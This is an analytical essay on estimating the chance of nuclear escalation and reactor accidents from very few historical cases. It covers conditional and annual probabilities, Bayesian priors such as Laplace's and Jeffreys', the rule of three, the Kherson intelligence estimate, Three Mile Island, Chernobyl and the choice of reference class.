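# Estimating the chance of catastrophic escalation from almost no historical cases

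## The problem of estimating what has hardly ever happened

In the study of war, escalation means that a conflict crosses a threshold of intensity or scope that the people involved regard as significant. The gravest is the use of a nuclear weapon. The United States used nuclear weapons against Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Governments still have to act on some view of how likely it is to happen again, and a small technical literature has tried to estimate that likelihood. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) dates the earliest dedicated analyses in the public record to 1981. Those analyses and later ones have had almost no past cases to work from.

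In late September 2022, the White House received a US intelligence estimate of the chance that President Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had driven the Russian army back in the north-east and were turning towards the southern city of Kherson. If they surrounded the 30,000 Russian troops there, the estimated chance was 50 per cent, up from an earlier 5 to 10 per cent. The journalist Bob Woodward published these figures two years later in his book *War*. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* reports that, on Woodward's account, President Joe Biden had his national security adviser contact the Russians, warned Putin directly, and asked China's leader, Xi Jinping, to help deter him. A US official confirmed that worrying intelligence reports had led the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to telephone his Russian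 counterpart on 21 October to warn against nuclear use. The 50 per cent figure itself rests on what journalists learned from their sources.

Those journalists disagree about the condition attached to the figure. The New York Times' *Biden's Armageddon Moment* reports a CIA warning that if a Ukrainian breakthrough seemed to threaten Crimea, the likelihood might reach 50 per cent "or even higher". Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, also ties the figure to Crimea. An encirclement at Kherson is a different event, and it was much closer that autumn than an advance on Crimea. The intelligence behind the figure was also thin. According to Stein (2024), in *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?*, it included an overheard conversation among senior Russian commanders about when and how Moscow might use a nuclear weapon, in which Putin reportedly took no part.

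In January 2025, Antony Blinken, the outgoing US secretary of state, gave a smaller pair of numbers. He told the Financial Times that even if the probability had only gone from 5 to 15 per cent, "nothing is more serious". According to the Kyiv Independent's *China may have stopped Putin from using nuclear weapons, Blinken says*, he was referring to the period when Putin seemed to be considering nuclear use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) connects the same worry to Washington's reluctance to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. Blinken may have meant the figures only as an illustration, but a belief about a difference of roughly this size still affected which weapons Ukraine received.

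### Periods and conditions

Blinken's 5 and 15 per cent have no stated period, and a probability of war has no meaning without one. A 5 per cent chance of war within a month is a much greater risk than a 5 per cent chance within a century. The usual unit is the annual probability, the chance that the event happens in a given year, but a forecaster can use any period as long as it is stated. In March 2022 Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster (someone with a measured record of accurate forecasts), estimated a 4 per cent chance that nuclear use would kill at least one person by 1 July. His forecast specifies an event and a deadline, and it isn't conditional on anything else about the course of the war.

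The Kherson figure is a conditional probability, the chance of nuclear use if the encirclement happened. To get the overall chance of nuclear use, an analyst also needs the chance of the encirclement. If that was one in ten, and nuclear use was very unlikely otherwise, the overall chance was about 5 per cent. An official who mistook the 50 per cent for the overall chance would have overstated the danger tenfold.

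The annual probability of nuclear war can be split the same way, into roughly the number of dangerous situations per year multiplied by the chance that any one of them escalates. One serious crisis a decade, each with a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear use, gives 1 per cent a year. So does one crisis a year with a one-in-a-hundred chance, but a government would respond differently to the two cases. Bunn, who describes a path from peace to crisis to conflict to nuclear use, regards avoiding crises as mainly a matter of foreign policy, while the later steps depend more on deterrence, negotiation and reassurance.

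Small annual chances also add up over time. If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over a life of 85 years, an annual chance of 1 per cent becomes about 57 per cent, and 0.1 per cent becomes about 8 per cent. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) relies heavily on this arithmetic, and in it the cryptographer Martin Hellman argues that even the lower rate is unacceptable.

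The formula assumes that the chance is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye objected that human affairs are more like loaded dice, because one throw changes the odds on the next. He argued that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. Nye also recalled that the novelist and scientist C.P. Snow concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". The total risk depends heavily on whether the yearly chance rises or falls. Richard Garwin, designer of the first hydrogen bomb, calculated that if the chance is 1 per cent this year and falls each year to 80 per cent of the year before, the total for all future time is only about 5 per cent.

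That refutes the claim of inevitability. It weakens the lifetime figures less, because Garwin's steady decline is an assumption, and people would have to bring it about. Interdependence can also raise the odds, as when one crisis leaves both sides more hostile in the next.

### Randomness and ignorance

A probability such as "1 per cent" can describe either the randomness of an event or a person's uncertainty about it. The statistician Stephen Woodcock illustrated the difference with a coin in Newsweek's *How can we predict a nuclear war*. Before the toss, the outcome is random. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the outcome is fixed, but a person who has not looked can still reasonably hold a 50 per cent belief in heads. Frequentists define probability as a long-run frequency, so they apply it to repeatable tosses but not to the covered coin. Bayesians apply it to both, because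 they define it as a degree of belief that is revised as evidence arrives.

Nuclear risk involves both randomness and ignorance. Whether a warning sensor fails during a crisis is close to random. The uncertainty about what Putin would have ordered if Ukraine had trapped his army comes largely from ignorance, which better intelligence might have reduced.

An annual probability that mostly reflects uncertainty about the underlying rate cannot be compounded directly over many years. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual chance of war is either 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. The analyst's probability of war next year is the average, about 5 per cent. Compounding that average over 85 years gives a 99 per cent chance of war. But the same unknown rate applies in all 85 years, so the analyst should compound each rate separately and then average the results, which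 gives about 50 per cent.

Ignorance matters more with rare events because experience is slow to correct it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of nuclear use next year and another gives 10 per cent. A year without nuclear use would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.1, since the two forecasters gave that outcome probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. Nuclear use would favour the higher forecast by a factor of ten, but even that would not prove the 1 per cent forecast wrong, because events with a 1 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

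Weather forecasters can check their probabilities because they make so many forecasts. Over thousands of days, anyone can see whether they are calibrated, meaning that it rained on about 30 per cent of the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance. Checking forecasts of 1 per cent takes a great many cases, because even if a hundred independent events each have exactly a 1 per cent chance, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them will happen. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment observe that checking nuclear forecasts this way would take a large number of nuclear uses and near misses.

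The Kherson estimate is even harder to check because its condition was never met. Russian troops left the city without heavy losses. According to a summary of Woodward's book relayed by Interfax-Ukraine, Washington pressed Ukraine to let them go, though this is a second-hand account. If it is right, officials took the forecast seriously enough to help prevent the condition it depended on, which left it untested.

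### What the record contains

The direct evidence consists of two nuclear bombs, dropped three days apart in one war by the only state that had such weapons. Its relevance today is doubtful. Carnegie Endowment researchers point out that Japan did not know the weapon existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender merely by threatening to use it. Such threats are central to modern crises. Stein adds that the 1945 decision was deliberate and that no conventional war has ever become nuclear through miscalculation. American planners in 1945 also did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

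Since then no one has used nuclear weapons in a war, though nuclear-armed states have fought each other. Bunn describes the 2025 clash between India and Pakistan as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between two such states. The fighting stayed conventional. We cannot determine from the number of nuclear wars alone whether a case like this should reassure us because the two sides stopped or alarm us because they fought at all.

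The US Congress asked for an assessment of what risk analysis could do with so little material. The result, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), contains no estimate of the risk, because the committee's task was to examine the methods. It reached three overall conclusions:

1. Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism have so few precedents that history offers little direct evidence of how probable either one is.
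2. The scenarios that might lead to them are numerous and involve many interdependent factors, and assessments often depend on the capabilities, values, perceptions and intentions of many experts and actors.
3. Different methods of risk assessment suit different situations and goals.

The committee found that expert judgement is often the only information available for some of these risks, and it warned decision-makers to learn where that judgement comes from and how it may be biased. It sorted the routes to nuclear war into seven overlapping classes: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. An analyst who leaves out a class will underestimate the total risk. The committee also called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", given the uncertainties and leaders' differing attitudes to risk. It had more confidence in narrower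 work, such as comparing how much different investments would reduce risk, or deciding which nuclear facilities to inspect and how often.

### Whether a number means anything

During the nuclear scare of 2022, Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, argued that nuclear strikes are so rare that nobody can calculate their frequency, so turning that frequency into a probability is meaningless. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that this objection applies only to frequentist methods and that Bayesian methods could still help.

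Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* recounts this exchange and sides mostly with Podvig. It accepts that a person can revise a subjective estimate sensibly, but sees no way of judging between one person's estimate and another's. For example, President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at one in a hundred. The paper also suspects that outsiders are biased towards alarm, because they hear every public threat but see little of the private effort to calm things down. Their estimates therefore tend to ratchet upwards even when a leader merely repeats an old threat. The paper recommends dropping the numbers, thinking through the pathways to nuclear use, and reducing whatever reward a leader might expect from taking one. Stein likewise holds that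 no estimate of likelihood is valid without enough cases to form a probability distribution.

This advice is hard to follow consistently. Stein rules out estimates, but then concludes that escalation through miscalculation was not a grave concern in the weeks before the 2025 inauguration, and that leaders who fear losses are much more willing to gamble than leaders who are gaining ground. The second claim compares two conditional probabilities. The Brookings commentators allow relative statements such as "more than yesterday". Anyone deciding which pathway to close first needs at least a ranking, which is already a rough set of probabilities.

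The better reply to Podvig starts from the decisions themselves, such as disarmament, which is Baum's example. Supporters of deterrence believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, while critics believe they make those wars far worse. They can both be right, in which case whether the weapons make the world safer depends on how much rarer and how much worse they make major wars. Alert levels pose a similar problem, because missiles ready for quick launch may strengthen deterrence but are also easier to launch by accident or without authority.

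The choice about long-range weapons for Ukraine has the same structure. Let C be the harm from withholding them and L the harm from nuclear use, both as the government values them. Withholding makes sense only if it lowers the chance of nuclear use by more than C divided by L. Officials who withhold the weapons to reduce the nuclear risk act as though the reduction exceeds that fraction, even if they never calculate it. *War and Chance* (Friedman 2019) accordingly argues that sound foreign policy choices sometimes logically require explicit assessments of uncertainty.

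Vinton Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet and Hellman's partner in the 2021 debate, thinks people can do without the figure. He argues that numbers confuse many readers, that others can twist them, and that any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable. Cerf is probably right about persuasion, but a rule of accepting no positive risk can't guide a choice when every option carries some. Even one-sided disarmament could embolden an aggressor, as Nye warns.

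A decision shows only that someone acted as if a probability lay above or below some threshold, and the belief behind it may be badly wrong. But a crude figure is enough for some choices. Hellman rules out 1 per cent a day, which would make war almost certain within a year, and one in a million a year, which would mean deterrence lasts about a million years. He then narrows the range to between 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent a year and settles on 1 per cent, give or take a factor of about three. The narrowing relies heavily on his own reading of past crises, and a sceptic could argue for a lower minimum. But he wants the figure to decide whether the United States can rely on nuclear deterrence more or less for ever, and he argues that an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is enough for that. A president could not use such an estimate to judge whether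 a particular missile shipment raises the risk from 5 to 15 per cent.

Analysts who want to do better than intuition can draw on six kinds of evidence: counts of years without the event, comparable past events, near misses, models that break the path to catastrophe into steps, expert forecasts, and simulations or tests. People rely on the same six to study AI incidents that have happened once or never.

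## What years without a nuclear war show

The simplest of the six kinds of evidence is the number of years in which nobody used a nuclear weapon in war. There were 81 such years from 1946 to 2026, treating 2026 as complete. Hardly anyone believes that nuclear use is impossible, even though the observed rate is zero, so statisticians ask which rates could plausibly have produced 81 years without it.

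### Three figures from a count of zero

With a constant annual probability p and independent years, as in the lifetime figures above, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. It shrinks as p grows, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 100. For 81 years without a nuclear war, it is 3.7 per cent a year.

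If the yearly chance of nuclear war were above the 3.7 per cent bound, 81 years without one would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The bound is not a best guess, and the 5 per cent cut-off is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose a different cut-off. A 1 per cent cut-off raises the bound to about 5.5 per cent a year, and a 50 per cent cut-off lowers it to about 0.9 per cent. At a yearly rate of 0.9 per cent, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war.

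Estimating the rate, rather than only bounding it, requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates before seeing the evidence. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" for data this limited and so uses Bayesian methods. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of the annual probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n years without nuclear use, the posterior (the distribution updated on the evidence) is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Its mean is the integral of p(1 − p)^n divided by the integral of (1 − p)^n, which equals 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. This is also the fraction of years with nuclear use after adding two imaginary years to the record, one with nuclear use and one without. For 81 years, the estimate is 1/83,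 or 1.2 per cent.

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. Its advantage is that analysts reach equivalent answers whether they apply the method to the probability of war or to its odds. Using it amounts to adding half an imaginary year with a nuclear war and half a year without one to the record, so after n years without a war the estimated annual probability is 0.5/(n + 1). For 81 years that is 0.5/82, or about 0.6 per cent.

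The twofold gap between 1.2 and 0.6 per cent comes entirely from the priors, and neither prior describes what a sensible person believed in 1946. The uniform prior assigns only a 1 per cent probability to the annual chance of nuclear use being below 1 per cent, and a 50 per cent probability to it being above 50 per cent. The Jeffreys prior assigns about a 6 per cent probability to it being below 1 per cent. Counting 972 months without nuclear use instead of 81 years leaves both annual estimates almost unchanged.

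A count of zero can also mean that nobody noticed the events. When researchers report that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Nobody is likely to have overlooked a nuclear strike in a war, but 81 years is a small sample.

### High rates and low rates

The chance of 81 clean years at different constant rates shows how much the record can settle.

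| Annual probability | Average interval between events | Chance of 81 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.02% |
| 5% | 20 years | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 years | 44% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 92% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against the high rates. Graves (2019) uses the same arithmetic in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* to reject a constant rate of 7 per cent a year, the top of another study's range, because it would have made a nuclear war between 1949 and 2019 about 99 per cent likely. A constant 10 per cent, the top of Hellman's range, fits the record even less well, but his preferred figure of 1 per cent is compatible with 81 years without a nuclear war.

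The years without a nuclear war are very weak evidence for choosing among low annual rates. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, concludes that nothing in the data or the arguments can distinguish one nuclear war per 100 years from one per 10,000. That slightly overstates the case, because the record so far is about 2.2 times as likely at the lower rate (99 per cent against 44 per cent). But it is only 1.08 times as likely at 0.01 per cent a year as at 0.1 per cent. Raising that factor to ten would take a total of about 2,600 years without a nuclear war.

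If an event is rare enough, we should expect a count of zero whatever its exact rate. Cancer researchers face the same difficulty when they look for molecules that are present in tumours but not in healthy tissue. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* applied the 3/n bound to candidates that had not been found in healthy samples. Under one criterion, the number whose absence had real statistical support fell from 981 to 8.

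When the data are this weak, the estimate depends mainly on the prior. Suppose two analysts in 1946 consider only two possible annual rates of nuclear war, 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. The pessimist thinks the higher rate is 90 per cent likely, and the optimist thinks it is 10 per cent likely. After 81 years without a nuclear war, the pessimist still thinks the higher rate is 80 per cent likely, while the optimist thinks it is about 5 per cent likely. The pessimist's estimate of the chance of war in the following year has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 per cent and the optimist's from 0.11 to 0.06 per cent, but the ratio between them has grown from about eight to fourteen.

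The recent paper *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses a catalogue of only eight nuclear close calls. It specifies priors for the uncertain quantities and calculates what follows from them, rather than estimating the underlying rate of close calls from the data. Its results therefore depend largely on those priors, and a reader who disputes the priors has little reason to accept the results.

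### What a first event would do

One nuclear strike would change these estimates much more than another decade of peace would. The Jeffreys estimate of the annual rate after k events in T years is (k + 0.5)/T. With no events in 81 years, it is 0.6 per cent a year. A nuclear strike in the 82nd year would triple it to 1.5/82, or 1.8 per cent, and would double Laplace's estimate. A second strike soon afterwards would multiply the Jeffreys estimate by only about 1.7.

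A single nuclear use would change the two analysts' estimates by very different amounts. Nuclear use is a hundred times more likely at a rate of 1 per cent than at 0.01 per cent, so the optimist's belief in the higher rate would jump from 5 to 83 per cent. The optimist's estimate would rise about fifteenfold, to 0.83 per cent, while the pessimist's would rise from 0.80 to 1.0 per cent. Their estimates, which had moved apart over 81 years, would then be close. The event would also change the conditions that determine the rate, since governments might disarm, build more weapons or retaliate, and no formula for updating on a count includes those responses.

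A study of whether nuclear weapons prevent war shows how much one case can matter. Steward describes how Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with pairs that had no nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus reported with 95 per cent confidence that the non-nuclear pairs were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war. Steward rightly finds this unconvincing. When one group in a regression has no events, the estimated difference between the groups can grow towards infinity, a problem statisticians call separation.

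Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller redid the analysis with Firth's correction, which in this kind of regression is equivalent to using a Jeffreys prior. Their answer depended on whether the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan counted as a war, and a difference of about 100 battlefield deaths would have changed its classification. If Kargil was not counted as a war, non-nuclear pairs of states were 1.6 times as likely to fight as nuclear-armed pairs (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 30). If it was, they were 0.47 times as likely (0.08 to 3). Counting this one conflict as a war raised the relative odds of war between nuclear-armed states by a factor of 3.4, close to the tripling in the simple formula, and reversed the direction of the estimated effect.

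### Reactor accidents after Chernobyl

Nuclear power had a predicted accident rate and a clean record, then a first accident and later a second. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, known as WASH-1400, calculated the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of components. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum post, gives the study's prediction as one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year. According to the post, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 came after only about 500 reactor-years.

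If the official prediction was right, an accident that early had about a 2.5 per cent chance of happening. Suppose the true rate was instead much worse, at one accident per 500 reactor-years. Those 500 reactor-years without an accident would have favoured the official prediction over the worse rate by a factor of less than three. An accident at the end of them favours the worse rate by a factor of about fifteen.

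Some analysts still counted zero core melts after Three Mile Island because they counted only complete melts and did not class the accident as one. G. S. Lellouche, of the Electric Power Research Institute, argued in 1981 that operating experience ruled out WASH-1400 having set the core-melt probability too low. Parry (1981), in *Comments on "WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction"*, replied that the evidence did not support this. Lellouche (1981) published an answer defending the conclusion for total core-melt frequency, but mentioned newer results that widened the 95 per cent margin from about 4 to about 9 under special statistical assumptions. Engineers did not establish until the mid-1980s that a large part of the Three Mile Island core had melted, so these analysts had counted zero before anyone could inspect the core to check.

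*Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (Lewis, 1984) used an approximation of the WASH-1400 results as the prior and the absence of a core melt as the only observation. The mean estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 4. The drop was large for so little experience because, when a prior spreads over several orders of magnitude, its few high rates contribute most of the mean, and a record without accidents makes those rates much less likely.

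After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, S. Islam and K. Lindgren asked in the journal Nature how many reactor accidents there would be. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards, F. H. Fröhner and others discussed the question there until the middle of 1987. The world had accumulated roughly 4,000 reactor-years with two severe accidents, a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years. Almost 400 reactors were running, so the next decade would add about another 4,000 reactor-years and, on average, two more accidents. If the rate was exactly one per 2,000, the chance of at least one accident in that decade was 86 per cent.

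The choice of prior matters much less with two accidents on record than with none. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate, the Jeffreys prior gives 82 per cent, a uniform prior on the rate gives 88, and a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude gives 75. An analyst who ignored the accidents and kept to one per 20,000 would have estimated 18 per cent. That analyst could have objected that WASH-1400 dealt with American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design, but this objection concerns which events to count, not the formula.

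Two participants, Chow and Oliver (1988), then reviewed the problem in *Predicting nuclear incidents*, using a prior taken from WASH-1400. They found that the failure rate for complete core melts had been falling with operating experience, while the rate for partial melts had "increased dramatically". The same years of operation had included a partial melt but no complete one.

The next severe accident came at Fukushima in March 2011, after roughly 10,000 more reactor-years. At a constant rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of a gap that long was less than 1 per cent. An analyst who started from the Jeffreys prior in 1986 and stayed uncertain about the rate would have put the chance at about 4 per cent. Either the industry had been unlucky before 1986 or reactors became safer afterwards.

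### Changing rates, linked years and starting dates

Studies of reactor accidents disagree about whether the accident rate fell. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compiled a database of events that caused at least one death or $50,000 of damage, and measured their frequency relative to the number of reactors in operation. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, a Scientists for Global Responsibility article about that work, reports that events costing more than $20 million became much less frequent after Chernobyl and then stayed at a roughly constant rate. Rose and Sweeting (2016) looked at core melts and found few or no effects of learning, depending on the database. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could occur within a decade. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* still lists only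 three significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years, most recently Fukushima. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, a decade without a core melt has a chance of about 30 per cent, so this record doesn't refute their estimate.

A record with no nuclear wars can't show whether the annual risk is rising or falling, though even two or three accidents would let analysts argue about a trend. When the yearly chances are small and vary, the chance of a clean record depends almost entirely on their sum. The rule of three therefore limits the sum to about 3 but barely limits the chance in the latest year. If the annual chance of nuclear use was 0.5 per cent for 71 years and has been 10 per cent for the last ten, the chance of 81 clean years is 24 per cent. So the record rules out a constant annual chance of 10 per cent, but the current chance could still be that high. Graves doubts that the risk has been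 constant or declining, because the number of nuclear-armed states rose from five in 1970 to nine by 2019. More such states need not mean more risk every year, and the clean record can't show whether the risk rose with their number.

A related problem arises if risk is correlated from year to year. Suppose history consists of 81-year eras, half of them calm, with a 0.1 per cent annual chance of nuclear use, and half dangerous, with a 10 per cent annual chance. The long-run average is about 5 per cent a year, which is above the rule-of-three bound, yet 46 per cent of eras pass without nuclear use, almost all of them calm ones. People at the end of such an era could infer that theirs had been calm, but they would learn almost nothing about the next one.

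Counting linked events as separate also distorts a rate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The number of events depends on whether the three reactors damaged by the same tsunami at Fukushima count as one event or three. Because the exposure, measured here in reactor-years, is also uncertain, the estimated rate ranges from one event per 5,000 reactor-years to one per 2,000.

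If nearly all the danger falls in crises, exposure should be counted in crises rather than years, which makes the sample tiny. Steward identifies three crises in which nuclear war was a credible threat: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and Kargil. Even if each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, there was about a 73 per cent chance that none would. With n = 3, the approximation 3/n gives a useless upper bound of 100 per cent. The exact 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of nuclear war per crisis is 63 per cent. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 20 per cent, and the Jeffreys prior gives 12.5 per cent.

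The starting date can also change the result. A count that begins in 1946 excludes the only nuclear attacks in history, which took place the year before. Including 1945 gives one year of use in 82, which raises Laplace's estimate from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent and the Jeffreys estimate from 0.6 to 1.8 per cent. Leaving it out is defensible if the event of interest is an attack on a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the count should then begin with the first Soviet test in 1949, as Graves's does. That shortens the record to 78 years and hardly changes the estimates. An analyst who thinks the Cold War was too different to be informative might begin in 1992. The bound then rises to 8.6 per cent a year, Laplace's estimate to 2.7 per cent and the Jeffreys estimate to 1.4 per cent. With any starting date, the record may also be biased because only survivors can do the counting.

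### How much failure-free operation can prove

Engineers face the same shortage of evidence when they try to show that a machine almost never fails. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described this problem in 1993 for safety-critical software, such as the programs that control an airliner. A common target for catastrophic failures in aviation is fewer than one per billion hours. Proving that from testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

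They also showed that, with a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same calculation, 81 years without a nuclear war give about a 50 per cent chance of 81 more, or 71 per cent with the Jeffreys prior. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something besides this record, such as a theory of why deterrence works.

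Later work on conservative Bayesian inference by Strigini, Peter Bishop and colleagues makes that extra confidence explicit. The analyst needs to supply only a defensible partial belief rather than a whole prior. The method then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with that belief could give. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that the annual chance of nuclear use is at most 0.1 per cent, and will commit to nothing more. Before any evidence, the remaining 10 per cent of the probability could all be assigned to nuclear use being certain, so the worst-case estimate of the annual chance is about 10 per cent. After 81 years without nuclear use, it falls to about 0.15 per cent. If the analyst was only 50 per cent sure at the outset, the estimate after those 81 years is about 0.44 per cent. With no initial confidence, the method gives no useful limit.

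Years without a nuclear war can therefore greatly strengthen a well-founded belief that the risk is low, but they can't substitute for having one to begin with. For nuclear war, the initial 90 per cent would have to come from an understanding of leaders, weapons and warning systems, and specialists disagree about all three. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer argues that even for reactors nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, whereas experience can support the claim that airliners are safe because they log tens of millions of flight hours a year. He suggests that regulators might resume studying the consequences of a major reactor accident, which they largely stopped doing after WASH-1400 declared such accidents too improbable to consider.

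Steward draws a similar lesson for nuclear war and favours missile defences, because engineers can measure how many warheads a defence stops more easily than they can measure deterrence. The strategist Thomas Schelling's objection still applies. A rival that sees a defence being built may be tempted to strike before it is finished, so trying to limit the damage could make an attack more likely.

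## Choosing which past events to count

Any estimate from past cases starts with a reference class, a set of cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to the one in question to supply a rate. Every event belongs to many classes, and their rates can be very different. For example, an analyst who decided in 1986 that Chernobyl was no evidence about American reactors would have lowered the estimated accident rate without changing the formula.

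The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. These figures do not show whether an Englishman with tuberculosis would suffer or benefit. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule does not help here, because neither class contains the other and nobody has records of the people who belong to both.

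Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism, which defines probability by counting. A Bayesian can escape it by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then the theory gives no guidance about what to believe. This limits Baum's reply to Podvig. Bayesian methods can be used even though nuclear war is rare, but a Bayesian still has to decide which past cases should change the estimate, and by how much.

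### Nuclear war next year, by seven counts

The broadest class includes every year since 1945. Luisa Rodriguez, writing for Rethink Priorities in 2019, divided one nuclear war by 74 years to get about 1.4 per cent a year. She gave the result little weight, mainly because the United States faced no threat of nuclear retaliation in 1945.

Analysts can count crises instead. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, analysed all 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019, including many between minor powers. Crises between nuclear-armed states are much rarer. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, used a dataset of 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", or pairs of opposed states. According to South Asian Voices, these come from only 20 separate crises between 1945 and 2001. *Survivability Not Superiority*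 counts 26 disputes, because the dataset lists each pair twice, once from each state's side. An analyst who mistook the 52 entries for independent trials would more than halve the estimated risk per crisis.

For wars, the standard source is the Correlates of War dataset, which includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses its 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Roughly 18 of those that began after 1945 involved a nuclear-armed state, if Israel counts as one from 1967. Wars between great powers have broken out about twice a century. Only two of them involved a state with nuclear weapons, the Second World War and the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other.

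For each class, the table uses the Jeffreys estimate, (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases and k is the number that involved nuclear use. It then multiplies this estimate by the number of cases per year.

| Class | Cases | With nuclear use | Chance per case | Cases per year | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, 1946–2026 | 81 | 0 | 0.6% | 1 | 0.6% |
| Years, 1945–2026 | 82 | 1 | 1.8% | 1 | 1.8% |
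| All international crises, 1963–2019 | 300 | 0 | 0.17% | 5.3 | 0.9% |
| Crises between nuclear-armed states, 1945–2001 | 20 | 0 | 2.4% | 0.35 | 0.8% |
| Wars involving a nuclear-armed state, 1946–2003 | about 18 | 0 | 2.6% | 0.31 | 0.8% |
| The same, with the Second World War | about 19 | 1 | 7.5% | 0.32 | 2.4% |
| Great-power wars with a nuclear-armed side | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.02 | 1.0% |

The annual figures differ by a factor of four, mostly because some include 1945 and others don't. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of cases, n, barely affects the annual figure when a class contains no nuclear use. The chance per case is then about 0.5/n, and the number of cases per year is n divided by the years covered, so n cancels out when the two are multiplied. Whether the analyst counts 20 crises or 300, the result is roughly half an event divided by the length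 of the record.

Once a crisis has begun, a government needs the chance per case, and estimates of it differ by a factor of about 300. An official judging the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan would put the chance of nuclear use at 0.17 per cent if they counted all international crises, and at 2.4 per cent if they counted only those between nuclear-armed states. Counting only the four of Kroenig's 20 crises that took place in South Asia gives 10 per cent.

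The South Asian figure is high only because it is based on four crises. None of them involved nuclear use, so the count gives no reason to think the region is more dangerous than elsewhere. With no events on record, the Jeffreys estimate depends only on the number of cases, so narrowing the class always raises it. Broadening the class lowers the estimate, but may add cases that had no chance of becoming nuclear. A border dispute between two states without nuclear weapons, for example, is weak evidence of restraint by states that have them.

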